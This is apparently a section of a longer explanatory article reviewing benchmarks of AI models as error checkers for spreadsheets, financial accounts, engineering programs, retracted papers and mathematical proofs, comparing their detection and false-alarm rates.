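Tracelight's own tool found 68%, and the company had an obvious interest in its tool outperforming the other two. Its figures for those two are still useful because they show how far detection rates may fall below the 81% from the cancer model. Opus 4.8, which achieved that 81%, found less than half that share in Tracelight's workbooks, which had more errors each and averaged 156,000 cells. The prompts and the mix of errors also differed, so the cause of the difference isn't clear.

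### Repairing and reading spreadsheets

The 100 debugging tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) test skills that checking depends on. Financial experts planted errors in workbooks averaging 21 sheets, and the model has to find and repair the errors without being told where they are or what kind to look for. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, fully repairing 12% of the workbooks. A single wrong cell anywhere in a workbook counts as failure, so this figure is not a detection rate. On average, Opus restored half of the cells that needed changing.

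The results by type of error show that these scores depend on repairing errors as well as finding them. Opus restored 87% of the affected cells when the error was a wrong sign, 45% when it was a unit mismatch, and only 18% when the formula displayed an error code such as #REF!. Anyone who opens the sheet can see an error code, so the difficulty there was working out what the formula should have been. However, an automated analysis of Opus's failures across all the benchmark's tasks found that the main causes were inspecting too little of the workbook and choosing the wrong cells to change. Those problems would also affect a checker that only had to report errors.

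A checker also has to read values correctly before it can compare them. In *FinSheet-Bench*, Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) gave models the text of invented private-equity spreadsheets, with layouts modelled on real ones. The models had to answer questions from that text alone, such as how many companies each fund held or what its average debt was. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 82.4% of questions correctly across 24 files. On the largest file, which listed 152 companies in eight funds, the ten model configurations averaged 48.6%, compared with 86.2% on the easiest file. The scoring accepted numbers up to 5% off, which is reasonable for answering questions about a spreadsheet but too loose for checking its calculations.

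An AI system's score for building spreadsheets is a poor guide to how well it checks them. In Tracelight's tests, GPT-5.5 was slightly better than Opus 4.8 at completing a financial model (68% against 66%) but worse at finding errors in one. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77% for building financial models on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) in October 2026, but this doesn't show how many planted errors it would find.

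The literature on these tests contains the same kind of error that Claude missed in the cancer model. Panda (2026) writes in *FINVERBENCH* that the best model in Ravnik and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 82.4% to 48.6%. Both percentages are in that study, but 82.4% is Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score and 48.6% is the average of all the models on one file. Nothing in Panda's sentence looks wrong, so a reader would have to open the other paper to notice the error.

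### Sound accounts that models called faulty

Panda's own experiment found the opposite failure. He took the annual accounts of 43 large US companies from their machine-readable filings and made copies with one error each, usually a figure changed by 0.5% to 20%. He used the same prompt to have 14 models judge all 105 sets of accounts, 43 sound and 62 faulty.

Nine of the fourteen models flagged 95% to 100% of the sound accounts as faulty, while Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none. The last column of the table applies the formula from the first section to Panda's rates, assuming, for illustration, a 30% chance of an error before the check.

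| Checker | Errors found | Sound accounts called faulty | Chance of an error after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% | 23% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 0% (only two passes) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% | 13% (only three passes) |
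| Seven others: three GPT-5 versions (5.2, 5.4 and 5.5), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | No passes |
| Panda's rule-based program | 52% | 0% | 17% |

The seven models in the second-to-last row have a perfect detection rate, but they gave the same verdict every time, so their verdicts carry no information. Llama 4 Scout's results are more misleading. It found 87% of the errors, yet a pass from it would lower the chance of an error only from 30% to 25%. It passed 15 of the 105 sets of accounts, and 8 of those contained an error. Gemma found far fewer errors, but a pass from it would lower the chance of an error slightly more. False alarms therefore have little effect on the value of a pass only when they are rare.

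The prompt contributed to the false alarms. Its checklist of sums included whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets, but Panda's simplified accounts left out many lines that companies report. In Cisco's accounts, the three items shown came to $18.2 billion and the total was $35.0 billion, because prepaid expenses and other current assets were missing. GPT-4.1 added the items correctly and reported an error. In Amazon's accounts, it subtracted tax from pre-tax income, got $60.9 billion, and flagged the stated net income of $77.7 billion. The difference came from items that the simplified version didn't show.

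Panda examined all 41 of GPT-4.1's false alarms and judged that 39 involved a real but harmless discrepancy. The model's arithmetic was right, but it wrongly treated the visible lines as complete. He argues that a calculator wouldn't have helped, since it would only have confirmed the discrepancy.

Full published accounts show most of the missing lines, so these false-alarm rates are probably much higher than a user would see on a real annual report. Panda wrote a second prompt warning that lines may be missing, but he reports no results for it. The checklist may not be the only cause of the false alarms, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every set of accounts as faulty when given a general instruction without it. Similar false alarms could arise with any paper that prints only some of the rows behind a total.

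For comparison, Panda wrote an ordinary program that tests 15 accounting relationships, such as whether net income is the same in two statements. It raised no false alarms on the accounts in the table and found 52% of the errors. It caught all 24 mismatches between statements but only 2 of the 16 arithmetic errors within a statement. The size of an error made little difference, because the program caught even small errors in the relationships on its list and missed large ones elsewhere. A reader can at least look up what the program tested and so know what a pass means.

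The program raised no false alarms on sound accounts partly because Panda had chosen relationships that hold exactly in those accounts. When he extended the list to 30 relationships, including ones that depend on missing lines, the program found every error but also called every sound set of accounts faulty. Missing lines therefore cause the same failure in simple software as in most of the language models.

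Claude Sonnet 4's success did not carry over to two later models from the same company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both flagged all the sound accounts as faulty. Someone who has tested a checker on documents known to be sound should therefore repeat the test after changing the model.

### The effect of rounding

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was also partly due to how Panda planted the errors. Changing a figure by a percentage often leaves decimals, so that $532 million becomes $534.66 million. These decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise report whole millions, and the model called them suspicious in some of its explanations.

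Panda rounded the altered figures as a company would and ran the model again. The model's detection rate fell from 100% to 79%, or 49 of the 62 errors, and it still raised no false alarms. With the same illustrative 30% chance of an error, the chance that one remained after the model found none would rise from zero to 8%. Qwen 3 235B's detection rate fell from 94% to 84%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66%. Panda reports no rounded results for the other models.

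The absence of false alarms also calls for some caution. The test included only 43 sound sets of accounts, so a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8% would be compatible with seeing none.

Rounding in real accounts also makes some errors impossible to detect. If accounts report whole millions, an error of half a million can disappear, and a total that is off by one may be correct. For this reason, Panda's prompt included an instruction to ignore differences of one unit. A checker for published calculations needs a similar tolerance and will miss any error smaller than that.

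### Other tests on accounts

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditBench*, planted errors in the accounts of large US companies and supplied an invented list of transactions for each. The preprint version, *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, reports that two much older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged every sampled statement correctly when given these records, whether the statement was sound or faulty.

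The models were much worse at identifying the error than at detecting that a statement had one. GPT-4 named the faulty entry in 74% of the statements with one error, and its accuracy on entries fell to 59% when there were several. A correct verdict of "faulty" therefore often came with the wrong entry, and an author who checked that entry and found it sound might dismiss the warning. The verdicts may also have been easy to reach, because the published template for the transactions gives each row's correct total above the transactions that make it up. The models may only have had to compare the statement with these totals, which an auditor rarely has.

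*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 973 longer documents, mostly Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. GPT-4o did best, though the models tested are now old. It found 79% of the errors that needed only general knowledge, such as an impossible date, but 57% of those that needed financial reasoning, such as a growth rate that disagreed with a table. Only 28% of its flags for reasoning errors were correct. GPT-4o had also generated the errors, which may have helped it find them. In *FinRule-Bench* (2026), models similarly handled single arithmetic checks reliably but did much worse when several accounting rules applied at once.

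He and colleagues compared their planted errors with 187 errors in 50 real financial documents. General slips made up 55% of the real errors, and reasoning errors made up 18%. Reasoning errors made up 27% of the planted set, so an average detection rate on that set would give them more weight than they have in practice. But a wrong growth rate may matter more to a reader than several impossible dates.

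### Engineering calculations

An engineering program can run without an error message and still be wrong, just as a valid formula can give a believable but wrong result. *OceanCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes simulation programs for offshore structures. Its developers inspected 100 of the programs by hand and found 48 valid and 52 invalid. An automatic test of whether each program ran to the end accepted all the valid programs and 22 of the invalid ones, so 31% of the 70 programs that passed were invalid.

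Sixteen of the 22 had set up the simulation incorrectly, which checks on the inputs caught. The other six had extracted the wrong result, and checks on the outputs caught those. One program passed the input checks but reported a force of +607.23 kilonewtons where the correct value was −607.23. A reader who checked only the size would have approved a force pointing the wrong way. Because a model made these mistakes itself, the result is more relevant to work that people produce with AI than a test with planted errors would be.

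*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) tested a stricter arrangement for analysing satellite vibration tests. A language model extracted the analysis settings from text, and fixed checks then examined each value before the software used it. The checks included units, physical plausibility and whether the value's supporting quotation appeared word for word in the source. They stopped every error in the values that the analysis used, including those the researchers had planted, and all 20 model configurations then reached the correct test decisions. The result comes from one test campaign with a fixed list of 76 settings. A published paper has no such list, so someone would first have to decide which values to check.

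## Errors that authors or journals later admitted

Planted errors may be easier to find than authors' own mistakes, so researchers also test checkers on papers that authors or journals later corrected, retracted or withdrew. They give a checker the faulty version and count how often it finds the admitted error, which the authors and often the reviewers had missed. Nobody knows what other errors these papers contain, so such tests measure missed errors much better than false alarms.

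### How researchers chose the papers

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a collection called SPOT from WithdrarXiv, a dataset of about 14,000 papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, and PubPeer, a website where readers post criticisms of published papers. A language model picked out about 27,000 cases in which a comment pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table. The researchers removed older papers and problems that a reader could see only with outside data or code, which left 273 cases. They then kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The final collection has 83 papers and 91 errors, of which 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

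Only 37 of the errors are wrong equations or proofs. Another 27 are duplicated images, and 18 are values that disagree between the text, tables and figures. The other nine concern statistics, materials or experimental setup.

In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy also drew on WithdrarXiv, starting with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn over critical errors. They removed the many papers whose authors had not said what the error was, and those whose problem was a bug in the code, unreliable raw data or an error in a cited work. This left 1,225 papers. They tested five models on 245 of them, about half in mathematics and most of the rest in physics.

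Both collections therefore leave out errors that a checker could find only by tracing sources. Either one could have included the multiplication error in the black plastic paper, but not the misapplied formula.

### Detection in 2025

OpenAI's o3 did best on SPOT, but it found only 21.1% of the errors in an average run, and 6.1% of its flags matched a recorded error. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 each found about 6%, and the open-weight models found less than 2%.

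These averages include the duplicated images, and o3 found none of those. It found 34.6% of the 48 errors that a model could detect from the text alone, and that figure is a better guide for someone who wants a calculation checked.

Son and colleagues ran each model eight times and report that the models rarely found the same errors again. By a slightly different count, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in at least one of four runs. If every error had an 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found 56% of them. So chance explains some of the disagreement between runs, but some errors were also much harder to find than others. Repeating the check helped more here than with the cancer model. On equations and proofs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in at least one of four runs.

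Zhang and Abernethy got higher rates from a single run. They asked each model for up to five problems that would invalidate a paper's conclusions. Two other model calls then judged whether any of these exactly matched the author's stated reason for withdrawing the paper. The table shows the percentage of papers in which each checker found the admitted error when it read the PDF.

| Checker | Both judges agree | o3 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
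| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 41.2 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 40.4 | 66.5 |
| o4-mini | 38.0 | 40.4 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 | 12.2 | 24.1 |

The choice of judge changes the rates a lot but barely changes the ranking. The Gemini judge was too lenient. In one case, the checker had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, the author had admitted an error in equation 13, and Gemini classified these as very likely the same equation. Authors often identify only the lemma or equation that is wrong, so even careful judging sometimes involves guesswork.

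Every paper had a critical error, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly approved 64.9% of them by reporting no problem. With the earlier illustrative inputs, a report of no problems would lower the chance of an error only from 30% to 23%. The file format also affected detection. When Claude received the LaTeX source instead of the PDF, it found the admitted error in 24.1% of the papers.

o3 had the opposite habit and listed the maximum of five problems for at least three quarters of the papers. It would rarely have given a faulty paper a pass, but it might have treated sound papers the same way, and the study included none. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, shows how bad this can get. He asked three open-weight models whether ordinary published articles contained clear errors in their research methods. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, said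 yes for at least 97% of the articles in each of eight journals. When Thelwall looked at some of the models' claims, covering 30 articles, he found two that were plausible. The rest were wrong or minor.

### Flags that match no recorded error

Son and colleagues counted every flag as false unless it matched a recorded error. o3's two rates imply roughly 315 flags, or about four per paper, but the papers have only 91 recorded errors. With that many flags, o3's precision could not have been higher than 29% even if it had found every recorded error.

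Some unmatched flags may also identify real errors that nobody had recorded. For instance, the first correction to the black plastic study did not cover the intake estimate, which was also wrong, so a test based on that correction would have counted an objection to the estimate as a false flag. Xi and colleagues similarly note that papers withdrawn from arXiv have not always been peer reviewed and may contain errors besides the one the author named.

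Son and colleagues doubt that models often found real errors missing from SPOT's records. Experts in mathematics and materials science reviewed the errors that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported in a few withdrawn papers, and found only one that was real and unrecorded. Gemini had flagged a surface area given in square centimetres per gram that should have been in square metres per gram, a difference of a factor of 10,000.

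Other flags came from misreading a paper. o3 flagged one paper for recommending an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre but using 0.2 in its experiments. The lower figures were for the final mixture, and 0.2 was the acid's concentration before mixing. The paper never showed the conversion, so the figures seemed to conflict.

In Zhang and Abernethy's results, o3's precision depends heavily on the scoring rule. o3 raised about 1,180 flags and found the admitted error in 118 papers. If one flag in each of those papers matched the error, its precision under SPOT's rule would be about 10%. Zhang and Abernethy also had both judges read the paper and decide whether each flag identified a real problem. Both accepted 350 of the flags, or 30%, and the Gemini judge alone accepted 55%. No person checked these verdicts, so the true figure could be well above or below 30%.

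When a newer model flags an error that isn't on the list of admitted errors, the flag is probably correct more often than o3's were. Bianchi and colleagues ran a GPT-5 checker without such a list, and experts confirmed most of the flags they examined. A precision figure from a test like SPOT is therefore best read as a minimum.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report the highest detection rate on SPOT's errors. They argue that one call to a model can't examine a long mathematical paper closely, because the reasoning would take more text than the model can handle. Repeating the call finds more errors but also produces more flags. If each call raises ten flags and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error, someone would have to check about 100 flags from ten calls to find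 it once on average. The calls may also concentrate on the same sections and neglect others.

Their tool divides the work between several agents:

1. A segmenting agent groups the pages by theme, such as theory or experiments. The groups can overlap, and their pages don't have to be consecutive.
2. The same agent allots more computing effort to the groups that are dense or complex.
3. Review agents examine one group each in depth, with the full paper available as context.
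4. A final agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch invented papers or theorems.

Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), while the tool found 26 (89.7%) using the same model. With so few errors, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (roughly 38% to 72% for the single call and 74% to 96% for the tool), but they don't overlap.

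One of the papers, on Banach spaces (a kind of vector space with a notion of length), claimed that certain maps never increase size, even when applied to each entry of a matrix. The single call accepted the claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample, exposing a gap that invalidates the paper's main theorem. This came closest to recomputation in these tests, because the tool tried out the claim on a specific case instead of judging whether the argument sounded right.

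Jayaram and colleagues warn that their figures are not directly comparable with those of Son and colleagues, so the difference between 21.1% and 55.2% does not show how much single calls improved in a year. The 21.1% covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images. The grading also changed. Son and colleagues required a flag to name the recorded location as well as describe the same error, while Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description, and one of them audited every grade. o3's 34.6% on the errors visible in text is a better starting point, though it still comes from a different set of errors and a stricter rule. Newer models have clearly improved, but nobody has measured by how much on the same errors with the same grading rule.

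The 55.2% is also far higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rates for planted mathematical errors. But Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, whereas Jayaram and colleagues asked for a detailed error report. The errors in Jayaram and colleagues' study had also been serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, while some of the planted errors were deliberately subtle. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

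The comparison between the tool and the single call doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the tool's design, because the tool also used far more computation. Jayaram and colleagues don't report what several pooled calls to Gemini would have found. For o3, four runs doubled the detection rate without any change in design.

They also report no precision for this test and no results on papers without known errors. The problems they list from conference authors' use of the tool include false claims that a proof is wrong. They suggest that a single model call on each arXiv submission would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers. But an author would still have had to pick out the real error from the other flags, and the test doesn't show how many other flags there were.

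### Other tests from 2026

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had acknowledged when posting new versions on arXiv. Their method also breaks a paper into parts, but much smaller ones. A model rewrites each proof as a series of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each module separately, assuming that the results that module relies on are correct. This makes it easier to notice when a proof uses an earlier result as if it were stronger than it is. For example, one competition proof showed only that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, but later used this as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign.

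The modules helped, but eight pooled runs of GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, still missed about 40% of the errors, both with the modules and with an ordinary request. Grading required only the right location, so naming the right lemma for the wrong reason counted as a success. Both approaches also raised several flags per paper that matched no error the authors had disclosed.

Barkallah and colleagues then built a smaller test with much fuller error records, using 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had described 24 errors. This time, a checker had to give the right reason for an error for the finding to count. One run of GPT-5.5 with the modules found 66% of the errors with a precision of 77%. An ordinary request found 54% with a precision of 76%, and repeating it found almost no more errors. The change of model explains some of the higher precision, but the increase is also consistent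 with incomplete records making precision look worse than it is.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gave the withdrawn papers that Zhang and Abernethy had used to four systems that write full reviews. Their own system, which used Claude Sonnet 4, did best, raising exactly the admitted problem in 16.1% of the papers, or a similar problem in 26.1%. The other three raised the exact problem in 2% to 9%.

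The looser rule counted some fair matches that would otherwise have been missed, but it also counted vague doubts. For example, one author had withdrawn a paper because of a flaw in Lemma 9. The review said that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established", which a cautious reviewer could say of most difficult lemmas. An author who received this comment might simply have added some explanation.

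The same system found more than 70% of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues planted in the main claims of AI papers. Its much lower rate on withdrawn papers suggests that real errors are harder to find, but other differences contributed. Teo and colleagues pooled four reviews for the planted errors, and they designed the system for machine-learning papers, whereas most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics. The reviewing agent also reads at most ten pages of main text, and half of the withdrawn papers are at least 14 pages long, so it may never have seen some of the errors.

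### Which errors authors admit

These tests include an error only if someone noticed it, the author or journal acknowledged it, and the notice makes its location clear. They leave out errors that nobody has noticed, which are the ones a reader hopes a checker will find and may be harder to detect than the admitted ones. But admitted errors had usually survived the author's own checks, so they may be harder to detect than the slips in an ordinary draft or spreadsheet. The tests could therefore overstate or understate how well a checker would do in ordinary use, and none of these studies measures by how much.

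Admitted errors also differ in how much they affect a paper's results, but a detection rate counts them equally. In one of Barkallah and colleagues' papers, the author corrected a mistake in the calculations behind a lemma, and the main results were unchanged. In another, the author no longer knew whether the main result was true.

Retractions are a poor source of calculation errors. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, matched retraction notices to papers in a large scientific dataset used to train language models. Only 27% of the notices cited errors or unreliable results. Others cited paper mills or manipulated peer review (22%), image problems (17%) or plagiarism (11%), and some gave several reasons. Collections built to test checkers filter out most of these other cases, but the cases left are mostly mathematics. SPOT has only 22 errors involving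 inconsistent data or statistics, so these tests provide little evidence about how well checkers handle tables of results in medicine or economics.

### What models may have seen in training

A model might name the admitted error because the retraction notice was in its training data, not because it found the error in the paper. Son and colleagues used papers from 2024 onwards in SPOT to reduce this risk for the models of early 2025. The protection is weaker for newer models trained on later data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, came out after SPOT, and its training data could include some of the papers and the notices about them.

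Models appear to recall few retractions. Thelwall tested three open-weight models on 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Given the title and abstract, the models identified only 12% to 18% as retracted, and when they gave a detailed reason it was usually wrong. Larger commercial models may recall more. But recalling only that a paper was retracted would not be enough to score on these error-detection tests, since the model has to identify the particular error.

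Training may even make a faulty paper seem more credible. Gracia estimates that the scientific dataset contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that it contains no mention of the retraction for 79% of them. Training a model on this dataset would therefore treat most of these papers as ordinary science.

Web search is a more obvious way for the answer to leak. Because retraction comments are online, Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no tools, and Teo and colleagues switched off their system's literature search for the withdrawn papers. Jayaram and colleagues don't mention any restriction on search in their account of the SPOT test. But their tool searches only in the final stage, mainly to remove false claims, so search probably added few detections.

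Outside a test, a reader would want a checker to find the correction notice. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of EU law and asked which version applied. They chose correctly 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When dated labels showed which version was the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. Models can evidently use a correction once it is identified, but a reader can't count on them to look for one. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, the best of nine free AI tools handled only 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly.

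## How often model judges approve work known to be wrong

Tests on admitted errors usually include no work known to be sound, so they can't show how well a checker tells good work from bad. In experiments that can show this, researchers collect answers that experts have marked right or wrong, ask a model for a verdict on each, and count the approvals in both groups. They usually call the model a judge or a verifier. Most of the answers are short, such as a comment on a program or a solution to an exam problem, so the approval rates don't carry over directly to a 20-page paper. But these experiments provide both of the rates that the formula in the first section requires.

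### Feedback on student programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Language models wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes, and human experts marked the comments from six of these models as valid or invalid. Some invalid comments suggested a wrong fix, and others referred to code that wasn't in the program. Fourteen models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the comments.

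Most of the judges correctly identified over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right, and a judge correctly identifies exactly 96% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. It approves about 67 right answers and 22 or 23 wrong ones. Of these roughly 90 approved answers, about 25% are wrong, compared with 30% of the original 100, so the judge's approval only slightly lowers the chance of an error.

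A judge that approves most invalid comments can still have a high overall accuracy. Only about 8% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92% of the time. A judge that approved 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would have been right about 91% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least lenient model, correctly labelled 53.5% of the invalid comments but only 83.8% of the valid ones. In the example above, 19% of its approvals would be wrong.

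The prompt may have contributed to the leniency, because it described the comments as a teaching assistant's work and included a worked example in which one of them was approved.

### The minority veto and a statistical correction

Taking a majority vote of the 14 judges didn't help, since the majority recognised only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto recognised 30.9% of the invalid comments and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones. In the example, 24% of the approved answers would still be wrong.

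A stricter veto, in which a single objection is enough to reject a comment, would catch more errors but could also reject many more valid comments. At least one judge objected to about 74% of the invalid comments, but all 14 recognised only 58% of the valid ones, so the group could reject up to 42% of the valid comments. In the example, it might approve only 48 of the 100 answers, and 16% of those would still be wrong.

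The veto was good enough for its original purpose of estimating what share of each model's comments were valid. Its worst estimate was off by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting and 17.6 for the worst single judge. However, the researchers needed human labels to choose the threshold of four, so someone with a different task or different judges would have to choose it again.

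They also developed a statistical correction. If g is the share of answers that are right, v is the share of right answers that a judge approves, and w is the share of wrong answers that it approves, then:

share approved = g × v + (1 − g) × w

Someone who knows v and w can solve this for g:

g = (share approved − w) / (v − w)

In the example, the judge approved 89.7% of the answers, so g = (0.897 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), which gives the correct 70%. Jain and colleagues estimated these rates for all the judges and comment-writing models together, using human labels for some of the writing models. With labels for five of the six models, the estimate for the sixth was off by about 1.2 percentage points. With no labels, the worst error was 15.8 points.

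The result is sensitive to the judge's assumed rates. If the judge in the example really approved 70% of wrong answers instead of 75%, the same approvals would imply that 76% of the answers were right. The correction also can't identify which approved answers are wrong. A company that checks thousands of calculations could use it to estimate how many errors remain, but it wouldn't help someone determine whether one paper is correct.

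### Judges that mostly err by rejecting

Not all verifiers are lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic verifiers that developers use to reward models during training. The table compares three of these verifiers with a typical judge of student feedback, again assuming that 30% of the answers are wrong.

| Verifier | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Chance of an error after approval |
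| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical judge in Jain and colleagues' study | 75% | 4% | 25% |
| Language model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 15% |
| Rule-based program on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions | 2.0% | 39.2% | 1% |

A pass from the rule-based program or AceMath-7B-RM is more reassuring than one from the other judges, but neither result is easy to reproduce for a published calculation. The rule-based program needs an answer key, and it mostly errs by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. AceMath-7B-RM was tested on wrong answers that researchers had made by corrupting correct ones, and natural mistakes may be harder to recognise. It also rejected so many correct answers that a user would spend a lot of time on false objections.

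According to Gupta and Joshi, whether a verifier mostly approves or mostly rejects depends on what it checks and who built it. Language models that judge answers mostly err by approving, but there are exceptions. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested models on code that describes computer hardware and found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct code. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) tested a reviewer on diagrams of how statements support one another. The reviewer found nearly all the planted defects, probably in part because the diagrams had only three to ten nodes, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams. The models in Panda's test that called nearly all sound accounts faulty were an extreme case of rejecting correct work.

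A judge that rejects most work will catch most errors even when its reasons are wrong. *RTLReviewBench* therefore examined the reasons given in 1,309 correct detections and found that 94% named the real defect. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset, but they cited legal code as the defect and never mentioned the reset.

### Proofs with gaps

Tests on mathematical proofs are closer to checking a published derivation, because a wrong step can appear in the middle of a convincing argument. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 university-level problems. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, where 0.9 means a "minor oversight" and a pass is 0.9 or higher. They passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs on the same scale. The table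 shows the results for three of them, and its last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Share of experts' fails that it passed | Share of its passes that experts failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because it failed 12.3% of the proofs the experts had passed, which offset some of its wrongful approvals.

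The judges also gave credit for missing work. Some attempts had failed for technical reasons, leaving only a restatement of the problem and an error message. The experts gave these zero, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5. In one case, its stated reason was that the attempt deserved credit for including the problem and for formatting. None of these scores was a pass, but such partial credit can raise a judge's average score.

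The size and direction of the bias depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, the scores from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 lower than the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in that field accept standard steps without a full derivation, while the models require one.

Results were also mixed for proofs with planted errors. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, wrote 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where each problem is worth seven points. They gave the judges a correct solution and a marking scheme. On average, Kimi-K2.5 graded the flawed solutions 2.2 points too high, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 points too high and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded them 0.7 points too low.

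Giving a judge the correct solution and marking scheme didn't always make it stricter. On a larger set of solutions with errors planted by a model, Qwen3.5-27B (without its reasoning mode) graded 1.5 points too high when it had both and 3.4 points too low when it had neither. A marking scheme lists the steps that earn points, and I suspect the judge sometimes gave points because a step was present, without checking that it was valid.

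Ospanov and colleagues reduced the leniency by having the model argue for each possible grade and then rate how fair each argument was. This cut Kimi-K2.5's average error from 2.2 points too high to 0.2. Its individual grades were still typically off by more than two points, but the high and low errors nearly cancelled out. Qwen3.5-27B went from too lenient to a point too strict.

Newer judges seem better. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs, accepts a proof if at least two of three calls to GPT-5.5 pass it. One of the researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. With a sample this small, up to about a quarter of accepted proofs could still be wrong. The system that wrote the proofs may also make few mistakes, which would leave the judge few to catch. *TCSAlgBench* also cites two other tests in which judges agreed with human verdicts at least 90%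 of the time.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, similarly report 93.5% accuracy for a cheap judge that was given the right final answers. They compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with GPT-5.4's and settled the disagreements by hand, so the test would have missed any mistake that both models made. These figures are also overall accuracies, which can be high even when a judge often approves wrong work. The judges of student feedback were about 91% accurate overall but approved most of the wrong comments.

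### "Sound, with minor caveats"

A common complaint is that AI checkers call faulty work sound and add a few minor caveats. No study seems to have coded the wording of such verdicts and compared it with known errors. The pattern is inferred from high approval rates, missed errors and inflated scores. For example, Alharbi's reviewers gave even rejected papers average scores of 7 or more out of 10.

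The proof-grading test by Gonzalez and colleagues comes closest to measuring approval, because a score of 0.9 means "correct apart from a minor oversight". One problem concerned the dual of a plane graph, a second graph with a point for each region of the first. The proof omitted the assumption that the original graph is connected, which the result requires. A human expert gave it 0.5, a score for substantial gaps. A Claude model gave it 0.9, called the construction sound and didn't mention the missing assumption.

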